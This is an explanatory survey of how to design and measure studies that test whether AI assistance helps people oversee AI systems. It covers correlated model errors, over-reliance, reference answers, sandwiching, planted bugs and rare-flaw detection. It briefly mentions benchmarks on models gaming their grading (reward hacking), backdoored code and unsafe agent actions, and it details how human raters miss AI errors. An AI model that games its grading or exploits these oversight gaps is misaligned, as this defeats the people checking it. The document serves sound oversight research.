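# Testing whether AI assistance improves human oversight: study design and measurement

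## What the test compares

In AI-assisted oversight, people use an AI tool to help them check the work of AI systems. They may compare a model's answers so that developers can train the next version on their choices, score outputs in an evaluation, or approve an action before a software agent carries it out. Checking gets harder as outputs grow longer and more technical, and AI help is an obvious remedy. Researchers study this approach under the names "scalable oversight" and "amplified oversight", and often call the help itself "rater assistance".

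In a test of AI assistance, the rater is the person whose judgement is being tested, whatever their job title, and the assistant is the AI system that helps them. The reference answer is the verdict the experimenters treat as correct. The unassisted baseline is the same task done by comparable raters, at the same time, without the assistant.

### One sentence, four kinds of help

Suppose a chatbot's reply contains the sentence "The Eiffel Tower opened to the public in 1887", and a rater has to mark it accurate or inaccurate. It is inaccurate, because construction began in 1887 and the tower opened in 1889. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave raters this kind of task, using sentences from the replies of Google's Gemini models. A rater without help searches the web, reads the results and decides.

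An assistant could suggest a verdict, such as "inaccurate", perhaps with a confidence figure. This is the quickest help to use, and a rater can accept it without reading anything else. The assistant could instead offer a critique, for example, that the sentence has the wrong event because 1887 is the year the building work started. This gives the rater a specific claim to check, though the critique still supports only one side. A third option is to show search results and quoted passages without a conclusion. The rater then has to do the reasoning and may do it badly. For example, someone reading fast could mistake a quotation about foundations dug in 1887 for confirmation of the sentence.

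The assistant can also split the task into parts, such as identifying which event the sentence dates and finding what year good sources give for it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested a version in which the model fills in the parts it is confident about, as suggestions the rater can edit, and leaves the rest blank for the rater.

### Two AI systems that may fail together

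One AI system wrote the sentence about the tower, and another helps the rater judge it. The two can be the same model, different models from one company, or unrelated products. The assistant helps with incorrect sentences only if it does not make the same mistakes as the first system. If both learned the same error about 1887 from their training text, the first will write the wrong date and the second will confirm it, reassuring the rater about a sentence it should have flagged.

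There is good evidence that AI systems share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The rate was substantially higher for models that shared a developer or base architecture, and for models that were individually accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that removes the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Harder questions explained little of this trend.

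Using an assistant from a different vendor therefore provides less independence than one might hope. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that errors stayed correlated across vendors and across two different kinds of AI judge. It suggests several possible reasons, including over-literal reading, unwritten scoring conventions, shared training and a reluctance to award top grades, but its data cannot separate them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that shared errors also make a consensus among several AI judges look like stronger evidence than it is.

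The main statistical argument for keeping a human rater is that people's errors overlap less with the models' errors than the models' errors do with each other. Shi and colleagues computed the correlation between the errors of each pair of judges, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means errors on exactly the same items. The correlation was 0.41 for human–model pairs and 0.60 for the two models, Sonnet and Gemini. That is a real difference, but human and model errors are still far from independent.

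### The two-by-two table

Each item in a test has one of four outcomes, because the rater is right or wrong and so is the AI. Shi and colleagues collected judgements on 3,957 items from eight datasets relevant to AI safety, covering such things as deception, unsafe actions by software agents and factual claims. With the raters working unassisted, and a vote among three of them standing as the human answer, the comparison with Sonnet looks like this:

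| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Raters right** | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| **Raters wrong** | 15.5% | 22.0% |

In the study by Shi and colleagues, the raters scored 62.5% overall and the model 65.3%, but on 28.2% of the items exactly one of them was right. Someone who could always tell which one was right would score 78.0%. No method of choosing between the two answers can score higher, because both are wrong on the remaining 22.0%. Assistance could in principle raise raters' accuracy above 78.0% if it led them to answers that neither they nor the model reaches alone. (Shi and colleagues report how often only the raters were right and how often only the model was; the shares where both were right or both were wrong follow by subtraction from the totals.)

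To test an assistant, researchers fill in the table again for raters who have its help and compare the results. Two kinds of failure can appear. Under-reliance means failing to use correct assistance, and the assisted table shows it directly as items where the assistant was right and the rater was wrong. Over-reliance means that following wrong assistance makes raters do worse than they would alone. Detecting it also requires the unassisted baseline, since a rater who errs alongside the assistant may just have met a hard item. Jain and colleagues therefore took the items the assistant got wrong and measured whether assisted raters erred on them more often than unassisted raters did.

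A gain in overall accuracy can conceal that sort of harm. In a talk, *Scalable Oversight*, a Google DeepMind researcher describes average accuracy rising with assistance while raters do worse than they would have on their own wherever the model is wrong. In a study by Shi and colleagues, raters' overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5% when Gemini split tasks into parts for them, but their accuracy on the items that Gemini, answering alone, got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The share of all items that raters got right and Gemini got wrong shrank from 13.2% to about 8%. Shi and colleagues treat these as observational comparisons between conditions, so the results do not prove that the help caused the drop.

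### Three comparisons

A study can compare the assisted rater with the unassisted rater, with the AI working alone, or with whichever of those two performs better. Most people have the first comparison in mind when they ask whether assistance helps. If the assisted rater outperforms both the unassisted rater and the AI, the human and AI show complementarity, which some researchers call synergy.

A single experiment can pass one of these comparisons and fail the others. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI's predictions 69%. Assistance raised human accuracy by 14 points, a large success on the first comparison, but the experiment failed the other two because the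 AI alone was four points more accurate than people with its help. The same study included a bird-identification task with the same interface, the same participant pool and an equally accurate AI. People scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI on that task, which passes all three comparisons.

Conversely, a rater with AI assistance can outperform the AI alone but do worse than they would unaided. For example, a rater might score 81% alone and 77% with help from an assistant that scores 73% alone.

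When the assistant is stronger than the rater, an assisted rater can easily beat an unassisted one by copying the assistant. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* makes this point and asks why, legal and ethical reasons aside, a human should be involved if copying is the best policy. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) had already noted that earlier successes with AI explanations came from situations where the AI alone outperformed both the human and the team. Its experiments used AI systems about as accurate as the participants, to give the team a fair chance of outperforming both the human and the AI alone. Explanations raised the team's accuracy where the AI was right and lowered it where the AI was wrong, and the net improvement was minimal.

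When the assisted rater gives the final answer, passing the third comparison means passing the first two. The pair can also be a system that collects separate answers and picks between them. Jain and colleagues, for example, sent raters only the sentences on which their AI had low confidence. The pair's score is then separate from the assisted rater's score, so a study has to report both.

### What 106 experiments found

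The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues helped make the third comparison standard. It covered 106 experiments from 74 papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. These experiments yielded 370 effects. To pool results on different scales, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores.

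People working with AI performed worse on average than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but much better than people alone (*g* = +0.64). Both averages come from the same experiments, so whether the combination appears to help depends on which comparison is used.

The average covers very different situations. Combining people with AI gave a gain over both (+0.46) where people outperformed the AI, but a loss relative to the AI (−0.54) where the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the algorithm. This is a hypothesis, but the two tasks from Cabrera and colleagues fit it reasonably well. The midpoint between the human and AI scores was 64% on the hotel reviews and 77% on the birds. Participants working with the AI scored 90% on the birds, which means they were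 choosing well between their own judgement and the AI's.

The discouraging part of the result is the part relevant to oversight, because rating is a decision task with a fixed set of options. Decision tasks averaged −0.27, while tasks in which people created something averaged +0.19 (not distinguishable from zero, on 34 effects). Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. However, the experiments end in mid-2023, and few resemble checking a modern language model. Only three assigned separate subtasks to the human and the AI in advance.

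The studies also gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined all 74 papers and found that the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only ten papers had conditions with such feedback. Those conditions did somewhat better on the third comparison, but the evidence is tentative and correlational because no study varied the feedback experimentally. The −0.23 is best read as an average over mostly short, single-session experiments without practice or feedback.

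### Training data, evaluation and the law

Rater judgements become training data. Shi and colleagues warn that if assistance leads raters to repeat a model's errors, human-approved feedback can still reward wrong or unsafe answers. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe a possible feedback loop in which weak oversight reinforces itself through training. They also stress that an overseer's presence does not make oversight reliable.

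A model's suggestions can inflate its evaluation score if they influence the labels used to grade it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), an experiment with 410 annotators on subjective labelling tasks, found that people who saw a model's suggested labels adopted many of them. The model scored much higher when graded against these annotators' final labels than against labels from people who worked without suggestions.

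Human oversight will also be a legal duty for some AI systems in the European Union. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on that output automatically. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, a July 2026 amendment, the duty will start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for systems that count as high-risk under the product legislation in Annex I.

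The law keeps a person in place even where the AI alone would be more accurate, so the comparison with the unassisted rater matters in its own right, as does what happens on the items the AI gets wrong. Article 14 names no accuracy figure or baseline. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) concludes that defining when oversight is "effective", or when an overseer has recognised automation bias, remains a challenge, and that tests for either will probably be complex to develop.

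## Choosing the items and their reference answers

A test can show an effect of assistance only on items where help could change the rater's verdict. If raters already judge almost every item correctly, an assistant can improve their accuracy very little. If the assistant is almost never wrong, it makes too few mistakes to test whether raters catch them. Accurate reference answers matter just as much, because a rater who corrects the assistant gets no credit when the reference answer contains the same mistake.

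### Five conditions for a dataset

Shi and colleagues set five conditions for their eight datasets. The task had to be relevant to safety by resembling something overseers do, such as auditing a model, attacking it to find weaknesses, monitoring it or scoring its outputs for training. At least 90% of the reference answers had to be correct, backed by experts or a curated answer key. The task had to leave the model room to err, which they defined as a score below 70% for the model used in screening. The task had to reflect current or near-future uses of AI. Finally, the dataset had to be available on terms that allowed the research.

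The items must leave the AI room to err. If it is right 96% of the time, choosing between its answers and a human's can improve on its accuracy by at most four points, and only eight items in a test of 200 would show whether raters catch its errors.

The answer key also needs to be more accurate when the assistant is better. Suppose the items are yes-or-no questions, the key is 90% correct, and its errors are unrelated to the assistant's. An assistant that is right 65% of the time will disagree with the key on 38% of items, and the key will be wrong on about one in six of those. If the assistant is right 90% of the time, it will disagree with the key on only 18% of items, but the key will be wrong on half of them. Raters who correctly side with the assistant when the key is wrong would appear over-reliant.

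Shi and colleagues reviewed more than forty benchmarks and ran a model on 100 to 200 random items from each one that survived a first reading. They most often excluded a benchmark because the model already did too well on it. The model scored 95.8% at detecting backdoors in APPS, a set of programming problems, and 96% on School of Reward Hacks, which concerns models that game their grading. On OS-Harm, a benchmark of harmful actions by computer-using agents, scores ranged from 82% to 98% once the task became a yes-or-no question. The researchers rejected other benchmarks that relied on an AI judge no human had validated, or that they could not obtain. They also dropped tasks where the answers from a person, a model and the answer key could not all be in the same format.

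They later removed two datasets. One was a general reasoning benchmark that they decided was too unrealistic and so complex that it slowed raters down. The other largely duplicated a dataset they kept. They disclosed both removals because removing datasets after selecting them can make results of this kind impossible to reproduce.

Screening for model errors leaves a set of tasks that over-represents what models find hard, so human judgement will probably look more useful on them than it would across ordinary oversight work. Tasks can also become less realistic when researchers adapt a dataset. For one of the eight datasets in the suite, raters judge which of two replies a user preferred, but without some of the earlier conversation that the original users could see. A rater may therefore disagree with the reference answer only because they lack context.

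### Where reference answers come from

An existing answer key is the cheapest source of reference answers, but it may be less reliable than it looks. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five datasets of long worked solutions, with experts either confirming each solution or explaining what is wrong with it. For one dataset, two clinicians answered each of 319 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. On 97 questions, neither clinician chose the answer in the key. The questions may have been hard, the key may have been wrong, or clinicians trained in Britain may have followed different standards from those of the American exam.

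Having more than one expert review each item shows where experts disagree. In another of the datasets, two doctors reviewed 2,383 sentences from AI-written arguments about surgery. Both found fault with 598 sentences, and neither did with 1,306. Only one doctor objected to the remaining 479, a fifth of the total, and Recchia and colleagues left these out of their evaluations. Excluding them makes the answer key more reliable, but they may well be the sentences on which an ordinary rater would most want help.

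Some tasks allow a mechanical check of the reference answers. Recchia and colleagues also collected 650 programming problems, half with a correct solution and half with a buggy one, and ran test cases to confirm the bugs. Programmers still disagreed with each other or with the original label on 32 problems, and a university lecturer settled those. The human experts' verdicts matched the final labels 98.4% of the time, so assistance could hardly improve the accuracy of raters this skilled. The problems could still be used with less experienced raters.

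A reference answer can also describe the flaw. Without that description, a rater who rejects a bad solution for an imaginary reason scores the same as one who found the real mistake. On the medical questions, a single clinician was 57.7% accurate at judging whether the AI's solution was correct, but identified the error given in the reference description in only 34.4% of flawed solutions. Recchia and colleagues argue that an oversight method is less likely to keep working on harder problems if raters reach the right verdict without finding the real flaw.

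### Sandwiching

Another approach is to choose raters who know less than the people who supplied the reference answers. Ajeya Cotra proposed this design in 2021 under the name "sandwiching", because the model's ability lies between that of the raters and that of experts. The raters try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and experts judge how well they did only at the end. This puts the raters in the position people would face with a more capable AI, but experts can still check the result.

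Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. People answered multiple-choice questions with or without a chat assistant that often made mistakes. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of specialised exam questions, and others from QuALITY, which tests comprehension of stories about 5,000 words long. The researchers allowed only five minutes per QuALITY question so that nobody could read the whole story.

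| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY, timed |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On both tasks, people using the model did better than either the model or people alone. But no experts took part. Existing answer keys stood in for them, and the QuALITY raters were "non-experts" only because their time was limited. The results also come from four people per task. The researchers hired five for each but excluded one who scored far above the others without help (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). Those two did too well unaided for the model to add much, so excluding them fits the logic of sandwiching. However, as Bowman and colleagues acknowledge, the exclusion also makes it harder to observe cases where assistance fails to help. Screening raters beforehand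 on separate questions would avoid choosing them by their results in the experiment.

### Planted errors and CriticGPT

If researchers put an error into an output themselves, they know what it is. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, OpenAI's study of CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model trained to write critiques of ChatGPT's code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one as if they had caught it in review. They also checked that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the team did not strictly enforce this.

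The study also used natural bugs, from cases where a contractor had earlier given ChatGPT's code a low score and pointed out a clear problem. These bugs were easier to find and less severe than the planted ones, and a person had already caught every one of them. Neither set contained a representative sample of the natural bugs that people overlook, which are the ones an assistant most needs to find.

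To find errors that the first review had missed, the team ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless", much of it not code. Where the critic reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second contractors gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. The comparison suggests that the critic found real oversights, but the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and reading the critiques may have influenced the reviewers.

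For the main comparison, contractors wrote critiques either from scratch or starting from CriticGPT's draft, which they could edit. They often deleted its comments or left them unchanged, and less often added their own. On the natural bugs, other contractors preferred the assisted critiques to the unassisted ones 60.4% of the time, and CriticGPT's own critiques to the unassisted human ones 62.8% of the time.

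Assisted contractors wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors alone, but not more comprehensive than CriticGPT alone. They invented fewer problems than CriticGPT, though more than unassisted people. When McAleese and colleagues plotted comprehensiveness against invented problems, the human-AI teams achieved a better trade-off than any version of the model by itself. Jain and colleagues later summarised the study as one where the team could not exceed the AI's own performance, which is fair for comprehensiveness alone.

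The measure of invented problems was fairly coarse. Contractors saw four critiques of the same code without knowing who wrote them, and rated on a seven-point scale whether each contained at least one "fake problem". A critique with five invented bugs could therefore score the same as a critique with one. The contractors had a description of the known bug to check against, but no reference for which other parts of the code were correct. Both evaluation sets also consisted of buggy code, so the results do not show how often the critic's false claims would lead a rater to reject a sound program.

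A smaller experiment in the same paper measured raters' verdicts directly. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a programming contest problem passed its tests, without running the code. The critiques gave no significant help. The team had to sample the model many times to find wrong solutions that would fool people, and an early version of the critic could not spot the bugs in those solutions either. Hard items cannot show a benefit from assistance if the assistant has nothing useful to offer on them.

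The CriticGPT model is no longer current, but researchers still use its method of planting errors. Recchia and colleagues similarly had a model draft flawed solutions to graduate-level science questions, and experts revised 165 of the 198 to make the errors subtler. The CriticGPT evaluation used only short code snippets, but other researchers have since studied the work of agents. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, visible failures or silent defects. When they missed the silent defects, they were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and some misread visible evidence of the defect.

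Planted errors can differ from natural ones in kind as well as in difficulty. One version of CriticGPT, trained mostly on planted bugs, tended not to report types of error that were rare among those bugs. An assistant trained this way could score very well on a test set of planted errors and still miss many of the errors that occur in practice.

The way researchers select errors can also bias the comparison. For the buggy half of their programming set, Recchia and colleagues chose bugs that a version of GPT-4 had failed to spot. That model would therefore do badly as an assistant on those items, and a human who beats it on them has not shown a general advantage. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to plant errors that look more like the ones models make naturally. Until that works well, a study can at least report results for planted and natural errors separately.

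### Reference answers that lean towards the assistant

The experts who write the reference answers may also use AI. Suppose an assistant errs on 30 of 100 items, and the experts saw its answers and accepted 10 of those errors as correct. The assistant then appears to be right on 80 items instead of 70. This adds 10 points to the score of a rater who copies the assistant and takes 10 points from a rater who catches all 30 errors.

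The medical questions in *FindTheFlaws* show how hard this fault is to rule out. The two clinicians assigned to each question did not see the answer key, but they did see GPT-4's full answer, because their job included evaluating it. Recchia and colleagues had chosen the questions so that GPT-4 was wrong on 80% of them according to the key. For the last 170 questions, they warned the clinicians how badly GPT-4 did. One clinician, who worked on all 319 questions, then agreed with GPT-4 less often (57.6%, down from 69.1%) and with the key more often (57.6%, up from 45.6%). The other clinicians, who shared the second set of judgements, showed no such change. Because the warning was not randomised, this is only suggestive evidence that the first clinician had been relying on GPT-4.

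Recchia and colleagues set aside the 97 questions on which neither clinician matched the key. Their counts imply that GPT-4 had got 95 of these wrong according to the key, compared with about 78 if its errors had been spread evenly across all the questions. The key may have been wrong on some of them, and GPT-4 and the clinicians right. On others, GPT-4's argument may have convinced both clinicians of a wrong answer. Setting aside all 97 is a sensible way to remove doubtful questions, but if it also removes the ones on which the assistant is most misleading, a test on the rest would understate over-reliance.

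The safest remedy is to take reference answers from people who never see the assistant's output, or from a check such as running the code. Scoring needs the same care. Recchia and colleagues used a Claude model to decide whether a model's description of an error matched the experts' description, and they note that this may favour certain styles of explanation.

### When errors are rare

Test sets often contain about as many flawed outputs as sound ones, because this gives the most information per item. In real oversight, flaws may be much rarer, and people tend to miss rare things. Most of the evidence comes from visual search, where participants look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one,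 and 30% when only 1% did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Targets are even rarer in breast screening, which finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

Psychologists distinguish sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell a target from a non-target, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the person requires before reporting a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a consistent finding that rarity mainly shifts the criterion. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence, so they miss more targets but also raise fewer false alarms.

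The example below applies this to 10,000 AI outputs, using Wolfe's miss rates and assuming that raters wrongly flag 5% of sound outputs in the test. If sensitivity stays the same while misses rise to 30%, the standard model of such decisions implies that wrong flags fall to about 0.5%. The middle column shows the results if the raters' behaviour did not change.

| | Test set, 50% flawed | Workload, 1% flawed, same behaviour | Workload, 1% flawed, stricter criterion |
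|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs | 5,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Flaws caught | 4,650 | 93 | 70 |
| Flaws missed | 350 | 7 | 30 |
| Sound outputs flagged | 250 | 495 | 47 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 94.9% | 15.8% | 59.8% |
| Overall accuracy | 94.0% | 95.0% | 99.2% |

Overall accuracy rises from 94.0% to 99.2% while the detection rate falls from 93% to 70%. A rater who approved everything would score 99.0% on the workload. Even if raters behave exactly as they did in the test, most of their flags on this workload are false alarms.

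A test set balanced between flawed and sound outputs can understate or overstate an assistant's value. When only 1% of outputs are flawed, raters working alone miss a larger share of the flaws, so a good assistant could help more than the test suggests. But an assistant that reports an imaginary problem in 10% of sound outputs would raise 990 false alarms across 10,000 outputs while catching at most 100 real flaws, and raters might reasonably start to ignore it.

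It is uncertain how far the visual-search figures apply to reading code or checking facts. The closest evidence is *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a field experiment on image labelling that found the effect in both individual labels and majority votes. Majority voting makes the problem worse when raters are more likely to miss a flaw than to catch it. If each of three independent raters catches a flaw with probability *p*, the majority catches it with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), which is 78% at *p* = 0.7 but 35% at *p* = 0.4.

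The effect also seems to depend on feedback. In studies of road hazards and blood cells that Caruso and colleagues review, it appeared when people learned after each item whether they had been right, and largely disappeared when they did not. Overseers of AI often get no such feedback, so they may be less affected than Wolfe's participants.

Testing at the real flaw rate takes many items when flaws are rare. Collecting 100 flawed outputs takes 10,000 items at a 1% rate, compared with 200 at a 50% rate. A practical compromise is to compare forms of assistance on a balanced set, then check the best one in a longer run where flaws are rare.

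Countermeasures from visual search research have had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, and that only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, but also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra images with known cancers did no better than having two people read each case.

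### When the AI exceeds the experts

All of this assumes that somebody can establish the right answer, which is becoming difficult in some fields. On the medical questions in *FindTheFlaws*, almost all the models did better than an individual clinician at judging solutions and at identifying the error. Human experts kept a clear lead only on Lojban, an artificial language with few speakers. The models in that comparison date from early 2025 or before. If an expert and a stronger AI disagree, the expert's answer is no longer an obvious standard for judging the AI or the rater who relied on the AI.

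One response is to keep testing on questions that human experts can still answer. Raters can be non-experts, or even small AI models standing in for people, as long as the reference answers come from someone who knows more than the system being judged. Bowman and colleagues hope to find methods that work the first time, without expert correction, across many tasks and increasingly capable models, and then to rely on them where no expert can check. The extrapolation is the weak point, because an assistant that helps a layperson judge a medical answer may not help a doctor judge an answer that no doctor understands.

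Another option is to use tasks where checking is much easier than solving, such as code with a thorough test suite. McAleese and colleagues expected their contest-programming design to become more attractive as models improve, because the tests give a reference answer even when no person could. Such tasks cover only part of what overseers do, and questions with no correct answer need different measures. Planted errors can also provide reference answers for some material that experts couldn't fully check, since whoever changed a line knows what changed, but they don't guarantee that the rest of the output is sound.

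Other proposals change what the rater sees. Shi and colleagues suggest that AI systems could produce evidence, tests or small checkable subtasks, so that people can assess answers they could not have produced. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person picks the winner. These methods may improve the rater's judgement, but researchers still need an independent way to check whether they do. McAleese and colleagues describe one that needs no reference answer for each item. Researchers would train one model on feedback from assisted raters and another on feedback from unassisted raters, then compare the quality of the two models. McAleese and colleagues did not run this experiment because of the cost.

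## Making the conditions differ only in the assistance

Researchers collect two sets of judgements on the items, one from raters with the assistant and one from raters without it. The difference in accuracy measures the effect of assistance only if everything else is alike, including the raters' skill, the difficulty of the items, the instructions, the other tools available and the software that records the answers. Random assignment deals with differences that exist before the work starts, but several of the worst faults in recent studies arose later, while people were working or while a script was counting their answers.

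### Assigning people, items or both

If a company lets its reviewers choose whether to use a new assistant, those who choose it may be the most conscientious or the most overworked, and comparing them with their colleagues would mix the effects of those traits with the effect of the tool. If the assistant is assigned at random, the groups otherwise differ only by chance, even in traits that nobody thought to measure. With ten reviewers in each group, chance differences can still be large, so a small study benefits from sorting reviewers by their score on practice items and randomising among those of similar skill.

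Randomising items prevents a supervisor from sending the hardest cases to the assisted raters, which would make the assistant look worse than it is. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, randomises tasks in its studies of developers. Each developer describes a task they intend to do and is then told, at random, whether they may use AI for it.

A study can randomise assistance separately for each pairing of rater and item. Every rater then works both with and without help, and every item goes to some assisted and some unassisted raters. If all groups judge the same items, randomising the raters is enough.

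Sometimes a study has to randomise whole teams rather than individuals, because people who sit together share tips and tools. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises matching the unit of randomisation to the way participants affect one another. Randomising by team requires more participants, because if teammates judge alike, six teams of ten may provide little more information than six individuals.

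Shi and colleagues call their comparisons of assistance conditions observational because their records do not establish that participants were assigned to conditions at random. They ran each condition as a separate study on Prolific, a site that recruits paid participants, between 23 July and 22 August 2026. Within a dataset, nobody worked in more than one condition. The groups were also very uneven in size. On 640 items about unsafe plans by embodied AI agents, which act through a physical or simulated body, 11 people made all the unassisted judgements, while 43 worked with the assistant that splits tasks into parts. At three judgements per item, that is an average of about 175 judgements for each of the 11 and 45 for each of the 43. The unassisted raters therefore had far more practice, and one or two unusually careful people among them could shift the baseline.

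Differences in timing can also affect the comparison. Jain and colleagues already had unassisted results when they began testing forms of assistance, but they collected a new baseline alongside the assisted groups because performance can vary with the day and the week, and skill can change with practice. They were less strict in a side experiment on bonus pay, where the assisted groups worked a week after the unassisted group.

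### Separate groups or the same people

Jain and colleagues divided a pool of Prolific raters into ten separate groups, one unassisted and nine with different versions of the assistant, so each rater worked in only one condition. Each group had about 72 raters, who judged about 36 sentences each. Separate groups are the safest choice when the assistant might teach people something, because nobody brings habits from one condition into another. But this design needs the most raters, because differences in skill between people add noise to the comparison.

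Having the same people work in both conditions removes much of that noise, because a generally strong rater is strong in both. Raters should not see the same item twice in quick succession, so researchers usually split the items into halves and swap the halves between raters. They also vary the order of the conditions. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports an experiment in which people classified images by their proportion of dark and light cells. One group started with a biased AI's advice and then worked alone, and the other did the reverse. The main risk is carryover from assisted work to later unassisted work. Comparing the groups on the first phase alone avoids this, because nobody has switched yet, but it gives up the advantage of comparing people with themselves. Using the same people in both conditions suits short studies where raters are scarce and the assistant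 is unlikely to have a lasting effect on them.

Another option is to have each rater record a verdict, see the advice, and then keep or change the verdict. Researchers can then count how many verdicts went from correct to wrong and how many went from wrong to correct, whereas comparing separate groups shows only the net result.

However, the initial verdict is a doubtful baseline. Raters who know that advice is coming may try less hard, and a second look can improve an answer even without advice. Including a comparison group that revises without advice would measure the benefit of the second look. Committing to a verdict also changes how people treat the advice. Jain and colleagues cite research in which requiring an initial decision reduced over-reliance, so an assistant that seems harmless in this design could still mislead raters who see its verdict from the start. Having raters judge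 first is suitable for testing a workflow that will run in that order, such as an automated second check after a reviewer has signed off.

### The multi-reader, multi-case design

Radiologists have a standard design for testing software that marks suspicious areas on scans. In its full form, every reader interprets every case twice, once with the software and once without, so each reader and each case serves as its own comparison. The two sessions are several weeks apart so that readers forget the cases, and half the readers start with the software. Twelve readers and 240 cases give 5,760 readings. The analysis treats both readers and cases as samples from larger populations, because a hospital wants to know how the software will perform with other doctors and patients.

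Each reader in that example has to make 480 readings. Dividing the readers into three groups of four and giving each group a different 80 cases cuts this to 160 readings per person. Each reader still serves as their own comparison, and several people still read each case in both conditions.

This design suits tasks with few qualified raters, such as reviewing AI-written medical advice. It works poorly for crowd work because many paid participants will not come back a month later, and those who do may not be typical. It also depends on reviewers forgetting what they saw, but someone who found a backdoor in a program in March will probably recognise the program in April.

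### Unequal panels

Many studies combine several raters' verdicts on an item by majority vote and score the vote. A larger panel usually scores higher even if its members are no better. Three independent raters who are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no items reach a correct majority 78.4% of the time, and seven such raters do so 87.4% of the time. If one condition used three raters per item and the other used seven, their scores would differ by about nine points even though individual raters performed equally well in both.

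Shi and colleagues ran into this fault on FACTS Search, a set of factual questions. They had collected some judgements before they built their rating platform, and because those records had no label for assistance, they counted as unassisted by default. This raised the unassisted panels to 7.26 responses per question, against about 3.15 in the assisted conditions, and the extra votes reversed the apparent effect of assistance. The researchers then excluded the older records from all eight datasets. They warn that any group using this design will face the same problem.

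Real raters gain less from voting than independent ones would, because they often get the same items wrong. In the first experiment by Jain and colleagues, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes based on about 5.5 ratings per sentence were right 80.6% of the time (an appendix gives 84.7%). Five independent raters of that accuracy would have reached 89.8%. On items that most people get wrong, voting lowers accuracy, and a larger panel lowers it further. The size of the distortion from unequal panels therefore depends on the items, and a standard correction cannot remove it afterwards. Researchers can avoid it by using the same number of ratings per item in every condition, as Jain and colleagues did in their later comparisons of votes, or by scoring individual verdicts.

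Fast raters can distort individual scores in a similar way because they contribute more judgements. Jain and colleagues limited this by analysing only the first 42 tasks from each participant in the ten-group experiment.

### Answers that the software drops

CulturalBench, another dataset used by Shi and colleagues, asks for four true-or-false judgements per item. Their script accepted only answers written as a number, a colon and then "true" or "false". Some raters put a full stop after the number or simply listed the four words, and the script silently discarded their answers. It discarded 25.8% of unassisted answers, which left about 2.2 of the three ratings per item. It discarded only 0.08% of answers given through the task-splitting assistant, whose interface allowed little choice of format. The discarded answers accounted for most of the assistant's apparent advantage on the dataset.

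A more tolerant script recovered 1,376 of 11,043 ratings and restored every condition to three ratings per item. Another 286 responses named only the statements that the rater thought true, and the researchers counted the rest as false. That is sensible, but it requires interpreting what raters meant, which probably affects a free-text condition more than one with buttons.

The panel fault favoured the unassisted raters and the script fault favoured the assisted ones, so researchers cannot assume that such errors always favour the same condition. Giving every condition the same answer form would have prevented the script fault. Shi and colleagues recommend piloting the whole process and checking, separately for each condition, how many ratings each item has and how many answers the software can read. Researchers can do this before looking at any accuracy figures.

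### Search and hidden AI use

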